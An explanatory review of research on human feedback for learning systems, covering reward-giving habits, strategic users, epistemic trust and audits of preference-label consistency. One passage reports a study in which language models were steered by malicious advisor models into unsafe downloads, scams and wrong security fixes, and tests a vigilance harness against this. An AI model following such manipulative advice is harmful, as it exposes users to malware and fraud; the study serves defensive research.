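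A reward normally evaluates what a learner has already done, but Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people also use rewards to indicate what the learner should do next. Eighteen people trained Sophie, a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen, to bake a cake. They could give Sophie a positive or negative reward of any size at any time, and could click on an object to attach the reward to it. The instructions said that these rewards were feedback and that participants couldn't tell Sophie what to do.

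Many of them tried to steer Sophie's next action anyway. Eight people attached most of their object messages to something other than the object Sophie had just used. More clearly, 15 of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or the empty baking tray at least once while it was still on the shelf and Sophie was facing it. No step of the recipe involves an empty bowl on a shelf, so they could only have meant "use this".

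The algorithm could not represent such a suggestion. Suppose Sophie has just turned toward the shelf with the flour still in her hands, and her teacher rewards the bowl to make her pick it up. The algorithm credits the reward to her last action, so she learns that turning toward the shelf while holding the flour is good. Many of Sophie's teachers gave up on object messages because they didn't seem to work.

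About 70% of all rewards were positive, and most people gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was doing badly. Some participants thought she would learn better from encouragement. Another possible reason is that she didn't visibly react to criticism, so people thought she was ignoring it.

All but one participant still taught Sophie the recipe, so these habits didn't prevent learning in a small kitchen with a patient teacher, though they probably slowed it down. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page reports that a robot learned faster and better when it was designed to take advantage of the way people teach.

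### Grading against current behavior

People also give different feedback for the same action depending on how well the learner has been doing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing any green ones. Some got a "bad" dog that walked straight across the green, some an "alright" dog that took a detour, and some a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted route. The dogs behaved this way for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the detour, so everyone graded the same first step, on a scale from −50 to 50.

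People who had trained the bad dog tended to praise this step, and the others tended to punish it. MacGlashan and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity called the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of what the learner currently does:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$ is the expected value in $s$ if the learner behaves as usual. A rough illustration could treat each route as a single choice, with crossing the green worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10.

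| What the dog usually does | Value of its usual route | Advantage of the detour | Average feedback people gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the green | 0 | +6 | +9.8 |
| Takes the detour | 6 | 0 | −18.3 |
| Takes the shortest route | 10 | −4 | −10.8 |

The feedback has the same sign as the advantage for the bad dog and the good dog. The alright dog fits less well, because a dog that repeats itself has an advantage of zero, yet people clearly punished it. Perhaps they were annoyed that two rounds of training had changed nothing.

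MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm for teachers like this, called Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH. After each action it changes the learner's settings, $\theta$, by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, f \, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

In this formula, $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the learner takes the action, $\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)$ is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest, $f$ is the feedback, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Praise makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by the probability corrects for common actions getting more feedback because they happen more often. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the learner ends up at a local optimum, where no small change would improve its behavior.

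Teachers who grade by advantage give less and less praise as the learner improves, which can make an algorithm that treats feedback as a fixed measure of quality abandon correct behavior. The researchers showed this with a small wheeled robot and an older method called TAMER. They rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward, because one reward was so much less than it had received before that TAMER lowered its estimate of the value of staying still. Under COACH, any praise for staying still makes the robot more likely to do it again. The robot learned five behaviors with COACH in under two minutes each, but the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm worked.

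*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to the game Minecraft, where the learner sees only raw pixels. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can settle on poor behavior even when people grade by advantage. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges when the feedback is advantage, reward, or a judgment of whether the action was the right one.

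Shifting standards affect comparisons less than ratings. If a labeler grades two answers against the same expectation, the expectation cancels out. In the table's example, the shortest route beats the detour by 4 whatever the dog usually does. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down, however, depends on what the labeler expects. Users of an early chatbot whose answers are usually worth 0 might give a thumbs-up to an answer worth 6, while users of a later version whose answers are usually worth 10 might give the same answer a thumbs-down. A developer who pools those ratings will conclude that people disagree about the answer.

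However, a teacher's standard can depend on more than the learner's general level. In *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, Sarin and Cushman (2023) asked 243 people to guide a learner to one of 64 objects that differed in six features, such as shape and color. By its third choice, the scripted learner had the right shape and color. Its fourth choice always had two correct features, but which two varied between versions of the experiment. On a scale from −2 (very bad) to 2 (very good), people gave this choice an average of −0.27 if the learner had kept the shape and found one new correct feature, −0.93 if it had kept the color and found one, and −1.32 if it had dropped both and found two new ones.

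The learner would have learned the most from praise for the two new features. Sarin and Cushman suggest that teachers first want to secure what they and the learner already agree on. If so, asking a teacher to compare two drafts wouldn't always help the learner. A user who has just persuaded a chatbot to stop using bullet points may reject a draft that brings them back, even if the two drafts are otherwise equally good.

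These teachers share the learner's immediate aim, which is all that Grice's kind of cooperation requires, and a person in the learner's place would probably have understood them. But they aren't rating how good the learner's action was, so a learner that treats their feedback as a rating has a misspecified teacher model. They are closer to pedagogic teachers than to literal ones, although they don't follow the equations for pedagogic teaching either. Screening for dishonest or careless labelers wouldn't catch them. Because so many people share these habits, the errors are systematic.

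### Users who train their own recommendations

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people behave differently when they know that a music service learns from what they play, skip and like. They recruited 750 people to use a custom music player for two five-minute sessions, and analyzed data from 657 of them. The player chose songs at random throughout, so any difference between groups had to come from what the researchers had told them.

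Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half believed the study was about the musical taste of the general population. Before the second session, some participants also learned that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others learned that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and the rest heard nothing about how it worked. In that session, participants who had learned about likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who had learned about listening time.

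People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and listened to each song for less time. They apparently gave up some enjoyment to teach the player faster.

Participants might have pressed the buttons only because the instructions mentioned them. Cen and colleagues reply that the "listening time" group, whose instructions never mentioned likes, used likes less than people who were told nothing about the algorithm. People who expected recommendations also made more use of controls such as pause and rewind, which none of the instructions mentioned. These results answer the simplest version of the objection, but people told that listening time matters could easily guess that the researchers cared less about likes.

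The experiment counted likes and dislikes but couldn't show whether they were sincere. Someone who rates twice as many songs may be giving an honest opinion every time. The evidence that people misstate their tastes comes from the survey afterward, in which nearly half of the participants said they try to influence the algorithms they use in daily life. Some said they ignore things they like so that the platform won't show them too much of the same. A platform that treats ignoring something as a lack of interest would misread them.

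In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. In five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each, the researchers told some participants that their decisions would train an AI to play the game. These participants rejected unfair splits more often than the others, even when this lost them a few dollars. According to WashU, the researchers' university, they kept doing so after hearing that their decisions no longer trained an AI.

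An AI that learned from these rejections would overestimate how much people normally sacrifice for fairness. That is a mistake if the AI is meant to predict how people play, but if it is meant to play as people think it should, the rejections may be better evidence than ordinary play. As with Coyne's three models of annotation, whether the rejections count as distorted depends on what the teacher is meant to provide.

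### Why a labeling job may be different

None of these experiments involved training a language model, and most gave participants a reason to care about the result. Ho and colleagues told the people who trained a single dog that their bonus depended on how well the dog did alone, although everyone got the full bonus. Sophie's trainers earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake she could bake by herself. A labeler paid a fixed rate per comparison earns the same whether the finished model is good or bad, and so has less reason to steer it.

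A labeler also has less opportunity to steer the learner. The dog trainers watched the learner's behavior from step to step, while a labeler working through a queue of unrelated answers usually can't see what effect her choices have. She may not know whether the answers come from this month's model or last month's. Sophie's trainers discovered when the system couldn't interpret their messages and stopped sending them, but a labeler has no way to discover this.

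The dog had one correct route, while a labeler's instructions are often vague. The sessions also lasted only a few minutes, so they can't show how boredom or fatigue affects a labeler's judgment, or whether she would still try to teach after her thousandth comparison.

The findings probably apply better to ordinary chatbot users. Someone who presses thumbs-down during a long project has a stake in the next answer and can see whether it improves. Like the listeners who ignored songs they liked, she may press the button because of how she thinks it will affect later answers.

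## Experiments on how listeners handle speakers with motives

A music service that knew why someone ignored a song could take that reason into account. People routinely do this with speakers' motives, such as when they trust a friend's praise of a restaurant more than the owner's. Psychologists have expressed this reasoning as a formula, which a learner could in principle use instead of assuming that its teacher cooperates.

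### Inferring the message and the motive together

The idea is to treat the speaker's knowledge and motives as unknown, just like the facts she is talking about, and to infer all of them from what she says. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, write this as

$$P(s,k,h \mid \ell) \propto P(\ell \mid s,k,h)\,P(s)\,P(k)\,P(h)$$

Here $s$ is the true state of the world, $k$ is whether the speaker knows it, $h$ is whether she wants to help, and $\ell$ is what she says. The first term on the right is the chance that a speaker with a given $k$ and $h$ would say $\ell$ when the true state is $s$. The other three terms are the listener's prior beliefs.

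Suppose that answers A and B come from two rival chatbots, and that either is equally likely to be better. Of the labelers, 70% are honest and pick the better answer 80% of the time. The other 30% always promote A. The chance that a labeler votes for A is then

- 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.86 if A is better
- 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44 if B is better

A learner that sees a vote for A should therefore be 66% sure that A is better (0.86/(0.86 + 0.44)). If it assumed that every labeler was honest, it would be 80% sure. A vote for B should still make it 80% sure that B is better, because only honest labelers vote for B.

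The vote is also evidence about the labeler. A labeler who votes for A has a 46% chance of being a promoter, up from 30%. If she votes for the same chatbot on three pairs in a row, the chance rises to 77%, and her fourth vote for it should leave the learner only 54% sure that it gave the better answer. But a single vote for the other chatbot proves that she is honest, so the learner should then be 80% sure of each of her votes, including the earlier ones.

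(The promoters in this example never adapt. One who knew about the discount might vote against her favorite now and then to protect her reputation, which brings back the difficulties that Crawford and Sobel found with biased experts.)

### Children and unreliable informants

Shafto and colleagues fitted their model to four experiments that other researchers had run with preschool children. In most of them, adults named objects and the child decided whom to believe. Four-year-olds preferred informants who had named familiar objects correctly. They also trusted their own preschool teacher over a stranger, but switched if the teacher got familiar objects wrong and the stranger got them right.

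In the fourth experiment, on lying, a puppet looked under two cups, one of which hid candy, and pointed to one. At first, four-year-olds always chose the cup it pointed to. After an experimenter warned them that the puppet was a "big liar", they chose the other cup about 77% of the time. Three-year-olds kept trusting the puppet.

In the model, this difference comes from what children expect of people in general. The best-fitting prior for helpfulness was 0.6 for the four-year-olds and 0.9 for the three-year-olds. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers set the model to make the younger children's expectations harder to shift before they fitted the priors. They also acknowledge that three-year-olds may not have understood the word "liar".

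A puppet that always lies about which of two cups hides an object is as useful as an honest one, since the child can look under the other cup. But the votes of the labeler who always promotes A are unrelated to which answer is better, so reversing them would be as much of a mistake as believing them. A learner therefore has to know in what way a teacher is unhelpful, as well as that she is unhelpful.

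Teachers can mislead without saying anything false. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues) gives the example of an investigator, funded by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but doesn't mention that most did not. Children notice omissions like this by the time they start school. In *Sins of omission* (Gweon, Pelton and colleagues, 2014), six- and seven-year-olds watched a teacher demonstrate one function of a toy. They rated the teacher lower if the toy had other functions the teacher hadn't shown, even though the demonstration was identical. After a teacher had left functions out, the children explored a new toy more thoroughly when that teacher showed them one of its functions, to make up for what might be missing.

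Younger children find this harder. According to *Order Matters*, a later study of the same ability, four- and five-year-olds could tell the two kinds of teacher apart only if they saw the fully informative one first.

The older children still believed the teacher, since the function they had seen was real, but they also looked for others. A developer could respond in the same way to a labeler who judges tone well but never checks facts, by keeping her votes and asking someone else to check the facts.

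### When weak evidence backfires

A weak argument can also lower a listener's confidence in its conclusion, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. A juror who hears a prosecutor call one unimpressive witness may decide that the defendant is innocent, because a prosecutor with better evidence would have used it. Grice's reader drew the same kind of conclusion from the tutor's letter, but the juror assumes that the speaker is trying to persuade rather than cooperate.

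In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) studied this effect with a game called the Stick Contest. A judge must decide whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, average more than 5 inches. A contestant who gains if the judge decides "longer" sees all five and shows the judge one.

Suppose she shows a 6-inch stick, and all lengths from 1 to 9 inches are equally likely. If she picked the stick at random, the chance that the sticks average more than 5 inches rises from 50% to 58%. If she always shows her longest stick, the other four must all be shorter than 6 inches, and the chance drops to about 4%.

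The researchers analyzed data from 723 people. Each first looked at an example set of sticks and said which one each contestant would show, then acted as the judge. About two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. After seeing weak evidence, these people leaned against the contestant's side, with an average rating of 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral and higher numbers favor that side. The remaining third, who expected something weaker, averaged 50.1 after seeing the same evidence. Even the people who expected the strongest evidence corrected far less than they would have if they had been certain of seeing the longest stick.

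Barnett and colleagues measured people's expectations but didn't manipulate them, so the two groups may have differed in some other way, such as how hard they were trying. A simpler model, in which evidence counts against a claim whenever it falls short of some minimum strength, fitted the judgments nearly as well. But that model doesn't predict that the effect depends on what people expect from the contestant.

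This effect could arise when labelers use a graded scale. If a labeler known to promote A usually calls it "much better", then "slightly better" from her may be a sign that A is worse. The effect can't arise with a two-button choice, because every vote for A looks equally strong.

### Lies that fit the audience

Contestants in the Stick Contest had to show a real stick, but *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) let people lie outright. In its first experiment, 212 students played 100 rounds of a bluffing game, alternating between sender and receiver. The sender draws ten marbles from a box and reports how many are red. In one version, the sender earns a point for every red marble reported, and the receiver earns a point for every blue one. The receiver can reject the report as a lie. If the report was false, the receiver gets 5 points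 and the sender loses 5, but if it was true, the receiver loses 5. The students thought they were playing against another person, but their opponent was a computer. They got almost no feedback, so they couldn't learn by trial and error which reports the computer would accept.

The students adjusted their lies to what was plausible. When five marbles were actually red, false reports averaged about 6.3 if 80% of the marbles in the box were red, 5.5 if half were, and 4.8 if 20% were. In a second experiment, with 258 students, the receiver could see only some of the marbles in the box. Senders tailored their lies to what the receiver would believe, even when they knew that belief was wrong.

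Receivers took plausibility and motive into account too. When half the marbles in the box were red, the report they accepted most readily was 3.6 red marbles if the sender gained from red, and 6.6 if she gained from blue. Oey and colleagues interpret this as people using the sender's incentives to detect lies, but the receiver's own incentives could explain some of it. When the sender gains from red, a receiver gets 7 points for accepting a report of three red marbles and at most 5 for rejecting it, so she should accept it even if she is certain it is a lie. The effect of the mix of marbles is better evidence, because the mix didn't affect the points.

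People generally aren't good at handling speakers with motives. Oey and colleagues cite 54% as the usual accuracy when people try to tell lies from truths, though most of that research concerned facial expressions and pauses rather than the content of the claim. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) asked people to work out the size and position of a rectangle from clues given by someone helpful, someone who picked clues at random, or someone who could mislead but not lie. They found limits in how well people reason about clues from the random and misleading sources.

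The liars' behavior matters more to a developer than the receivers' does. A filter that rejects implausible votes will catch a careless labeler, but a dishonest labeler who can guess what the filter accepts will keep her lies within that range, as the students did.

### Language models as listeners

A developer who wants a learner to consider motives might have a language model read labelers' comments along with information about who wrote them. Three experiments in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bear on whether this would work.

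In the first experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in a picture, then saw another player's estimate and could revise their own. They moved closer to the other player's estimate when they were told they had spied on that player's real answer than when they were told the player had offered it as advice. Human players had done the same.

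The second used recommendations about finance, property and medicine. The person making the recommendation ranged from a stranger to a romantic partner, and stood to earn between nothing and $1,000 from it. The researchers asked each model how far it trusted each person, how attractive the payment was and how good the recommended option was. They then checked whether the last answer followed from the first two, according to a formula in which the speaker's goal is

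$$\lambda \times \text{listener's reward} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{speaker's reward}$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely generous one. The correlation with the formula was 0.91 for GPT-4o and between 0.79 and 0.88 for three other large models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did worse. The two from OpenAI scored about 0.7 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.33.

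The third experiment replaced these scenarios with 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlations fell below 0.2. Adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them to at most 0.31. The models did worse on longer segments, which suggests that they overlooked the motive among other details. All of these scores measure whether a model's judgments are consistent with each other, not whether they are right about any of the products.

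Newer models have similar trouble. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, three kinds of task: finding a safe download among malicious websites, choosing the best deal among listings that included a scam, and picking the code change that fixed a security hole. Another model offered advice that was either helpful or designed to make them fail. Without advice, the models succeeded about 71% of the time. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice cut it to about 31%.

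The models could recognize bad advice when asked. On a scale from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), they rated the malicious suggestions −0.47 on average and the helpful ones 0.54. Unless prompted, however, they either didn't make this assessment or didn't act on it. Robinson and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be partly responsible, because it rewards models for going along with users, but they didn't test this.

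They tried two remedies. One was a warning that the advice might be manipulative. The other was a program, which they call a vigilance harness, that keeps a running estimate $\lambda$ of how useful the advisor is. Each time the advisor suggests something, a separate query estimates the value $v$ of the suggested action without seeing the advisor's arguments. The program then updates its estimate:

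$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + 0.5\,|v|\,(P - \lambda), \qquad P = \frac{(1+v)\,\lambda}{(1+v)\,\lambda + (1-v)(1-\lambda)}$$

$P$ is the probability, by Bayes' rule, that the advisor is benevolent. If the advisor and the model disagree about what to do, the program follows the advisor only when $\lambda$ is higher than the model's own success rate at the task. The average changes that the researchers report imply roughly these success rates:

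| | No remedy | Warning | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious advice | 31% | 49% | 67% |
| Good advice | 91% | 76% | 74% |

The abstract describes the harness as keeping the benefit of good advice, but little of that benefit is left. With the harness, models did about as well as they had with no advisor at all. The formula shows why. Suppose that $\lambda$ starts at 0.5, the model's own success rate is 70%, and the advisor makes a good suggestion with a value of 0.54. That raises $\lambda$ only to about 0.57, so the program ignores the suggestion. It would take four suggestions like this before it began to listen, and in two of the three kinds of task there is only one decision to make. (The experiment was also small, with 24 tasks in all.)

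A model that guesses people's motives may also be too charitable. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compares people's ratings of motives with those of respondents simulated by Gemma and Claude models, and finds the simulated ratings more charitable. Three-year-olds seem to have a similar bias.

### What pooled labels leave out

The children knew which puppet had lied, and the judges knew what the contestant wanted. But preference data often don't include who cast a vote or what that person stood to gain.

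Without this information, the totals can be impossible to interpret. Suppose A gets 60 votes out of 100. The labelers may all be honest and A slightly better, or half of them may always promote A while the other half are honest and right 80% of the time. In the second case B is better, and A's votes come from 50 promoters and 10 honest mistakes. As with the labelers who had no skip button, more votes wouldn't show which explanation is right. If the learner knew that exactly 30% of labelers were promoters and that the rest were right 80% of the time, it could work out the answer from the totals, but it would have to get those figures from somewhere else.

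Recording who gave each label helps reveal promoters, because they never vote against their favorite. Algorithms that estimate each labeler's reliability depend on records like these. But an honest person with unusual preferences can look like a promoter in the same records.

In Shafto and colleagues' model, learners trust majorities, as the children did, because ignorant or unhelpful people are unlikely to agree by chance. The researchers add that this assumes no collusion. Labelers who share a habit, such as favoring long answers, break this assumption without talking to each other. Agreement is also weaker evidence when there are only two options. Three people answering at random will all agree 1 time in 4 with two options, but 1 time in 16 with four.

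The model also assumes that there is one right answer, as there is with the name of an object. Suppose a blind labeler uses a screen reader and votes against answers with tables 20 times in a row because tables are tedious to listen to, although most people like them. Suppose also that the learner considers only two possibilities, that she shares the majority's taste but makes mistakes 20% of the time, or that she is promoting answers without tables. It will assign a probability close to 1 to the second. The error comes from the choice of hypotheses rather than from Bayes' rule, because neither hypothesis allows for an honest labeler with different preferences.

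Adding that possibility makes the learner less sure, but the learner still can't tell which kind of labeler she is. A promoter and an honest dissenter can cast the same votes, so the learner has to rely on how common each kind is, or on evidence from outside the votes. It might help to know who pays her, whether she answers factual questions correctly, or what reasons she gives.

The 66% in the first example was a justified discount because the learner had a reason, apart from the votes, to believe that some people would vote for A regardless. The learner reduced the weight of votes for A and did not change the weight of votes for B. A developer who removes people because they often disagree with the majority has no such reason, and also loses everything else those people had to say. The blind labeler, for example, may be the only person in the pool who can tell the developer that the tables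 are a problem.

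## Audits of fatigue and inconsistency in preference data

Nobody can prove that a single preference label is wrong, so an audit has to look for patterns across many labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares two methods, checking a labeler against experts and checking her against her own earlier answers. The second often works better, especially on pairs that divide people evenly. If experts split 50–50 on a pair, comparison with experts can't distinguish an honest labeler from someone flipping a coin, because each will agree with a randomly chosen expert half the time.

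### What the usual checks can detect

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Show the same pair again later | Random clicking; weak or unstable preferences | A fixed habit, such as always picking the longer answer |
| Reword the item or the question | Judgments that depend on wording | A misunderstanding that applies to both wordings |
| Swap left and right | A habit of clicking one side | Any habit that concerns the answers themselves |
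| Look for runs of identical answers | Pressing one button, or falling back on one label | Random clicking |
| Time each item | Choices too fast to have involved reading | Someone who waits before clicking |
| Compare labelers with each other | A labeler who is out of step | A mistake that everyone makes |

An exhausted labeler who infringes a maxim by always picking the shorter answer would pass the first four, and might pass the other two.

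Repeated judgments need careful interpretation. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers a second time after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

That sounds poor, but an honest, noisy labeler would do about as well. If she picks her usual favorite with probability $p$ on each occasion, she repeats her choice with probability

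$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is 68% when $p$ is 80%. (The scale had a middle option, so some people may have moved to "about the same" rather than switched sides.) A low repeat rate can therefore mean that the labeler was careless or that the answers were close. The researchers dealt with this by building their reward model only from "much better" choices, which left 291 of 821 judgments.

*PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual comparison of chatbots, repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the two answers swapped. People gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average, whereas someone who always chose the answer on the left would have reversed their verdict on every repeat.

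Audits that look for runs of clicks on the same side also need a baseline. If the software places answers at random, an honest labeler's runs will average two clicks. Over 1,000 comparisons she will probably produce at least one run of ten or more by chance, so a run of ten is weak evidence of a problem.

Time per item is harder to interpret. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared pairs of stories of roughly 500 words each, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. Reading both stories in 108 seconds means reading over 550 words a minute, about twice as fast as most adults. The researchers kept one very fast annotator partly because the pace stayed steady. A steady pace is evidence against growing fatigue, but someone who skimmed from the start would also have one. Speed can also reflect an easy choice. *ResponseRank*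 (2025) found response time only a weak guide to how strongly people preferred an answer, possibly because some fast labelers were careless rather than sure. A normal time doesn't show that someone read everything, either. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded people's reading and found that they tended to skip the later parts of answers.

### Labels with no preference behind them

All of these checks assume that the labeler has a preference and look for departures from it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that she often doesn't have one. They start from research on political surveys, in which Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people asked the same question months apart gave essentially random answers. Later researchers suggested that people without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. So being helpful in the everyday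 sense can lead someone to break Grice's maxim of quality.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four kinds:

- Non-attitude: the person has no preference and answers because the task requires an answer.
- Constructed preference: she makes up her mind on the spot from whatever stands out, and might decide differently another day.
- Measurement artifact: the label comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing scale or careless reading.
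- Genuine preference: she has a real view, which typically survives rewording and the passage of time, though it may not be fully settled.

They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct preferences, fix the task where it produces artifacts, and train on genuine preferences.

The researchers looked for inconsistent scores in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Both used scales of about 100 points. The researchers paired similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

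| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Rate for the median annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 | 16.3 |

These rates include many judgments that aren't inconsistent in the ordinary sense. PRISM's annotators were scoring answers, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same answer twice. In the other 71, annotators gave different scores to different answers, as labelers are supposed to do. (An appendix gives PRISM a rate of 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, based on a much larger set of 43,933 pairs. That is closer to the median annotator's rate.) In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in how harmful they were. One pair asked for a description of children tormenting a cat and for a more graphic version with injuries. The researchers' breakdown implies that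 in 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the person had correctly given the worse prompt a higher harm score.

The stronger evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which someone scored the same reply from the same model at least 15 points apart. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four were artifacts, such as scores of 47 and then 1 for a reply that only repeated the question. The last was a genuine but unsettled preference.

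The classification depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the reply, so greetings were almost certain to count as non-attitudes. A person's score for a greeting might also depend on what she had just seen, as it did for the people who trained virtual dogs. The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the cases don't show how common non-attitudes are.

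In PluriHarms, three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. Scores within a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 judgments. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request phrased in terms of boron levels and automatic shutdown. The rate of such differences ranged from 5% for a harmless pair about Goldman Sachs executives to 24% for the reactor pair. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

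Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks can't detect when labelers interpret a word such as "helpful" differently, because each labeler can be perfectly consistent.

### Whether filtering removes noise or people

An obvious use for an audit is to drop the least consistent annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues report that dropping them reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and raised average scores by about 13 points. More consistent annotators also tended to judge content more harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm score. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is biased toward permissive judgments, so it won't cancel out.

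Both headline numbers probably overstate the effect. The 13 points is the difference between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The appendix reports that verdicts from samples of five annotators changed on 17 prompts when the samples came only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two counts divided by the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. Filtering out the less consistent half would have reversed the verdict on only 17 prompts, or about 11%. Dropping half of the annotators at random would also reverse some close verdicts.

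A bigger problem is how the filter defines inconsistency. It doesn't use repeated items. For each annotator and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, it computes

$$\frac{\text{variance of her scores within the theme}}{\text{variance expected in random sets of her scores}}$$

Suppose two people score five prompts about drugs, ranging from a question about safe storage to a request for a fentanyl recipe, and one gives every prompt 90 while the other gives them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 100. Both might repeat every score a week later, but under the formula the first person is perfectly consistent and the second could easily rank among the least consistent. The second person may be paying more attention to what each prompt asks for. This could also explain part of the link with permissiveness, because someone who regards everything on a dangerous topic as harmful will have a high average and little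 variance.

The filter removes people with more lenient views, but nobody has shown that those people were less reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues also found no separate cluster of bad annotators, and background and personality barely predicted who was inconsistent. They leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of people's preferences about robots' behavior, uses a measure closer to the intended one. Its participants judged 20 of 1,800 scenarios twice, and those who gave the same judgments both times got more weight, whether or not they agreed with anyone else. The blind labeler who dislikes tables would keep her full influence under this rule, but so would someone who always picks the longer answer.

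Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that adding 5% more labels as repeats would raise the cost of a 10,000-label job from $5,000 to $5,250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. With 20, someone flipping a coin has less than a 1% chance of matching her earlier answers 16 or more times, so she is easy to spot. But 20 repeats are too few to distinguish reliably between people who match themselves 70% and 80% of the time.

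### Agreement between labelers

Developers more often compare labelers with other people. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers agreed with their hired labelers on 38% of judgments about sentiment and 46% of judgments about summaries, where guessing would give 25%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers who chose between two summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports agreement rates of 72.6% among labelers who had passed a screening test and 77.3% among others who hadn't taken it.

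Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked to judge. Annotators for *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, agreed 70% of the time about which answer was more helpful and 86% of the time about which was more harmless.

Recent figures are similar. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Researchers often correct such rates for chance with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With chance agreement at 50%, kappa here is (0.714 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.43. It was 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts. The wording of instructions also affects agreement. When *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gave ten skilled annotators reworded instructions for the same task, kappa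 shifted by about 0.07.

Some of this disagreement behaves like random error. If two labelers agree 72% of the time and make independent mistakes on equally hard pairs, each picks the option most labelers would choose about 83% of the time. The majority of three such labelers should then agree with a researcher who errs as often as they do about 78% of the time. In the 2020 summary project, taking the majority of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, close to that prediction. This result doesn't rule out a bias that labelers and researchers share.

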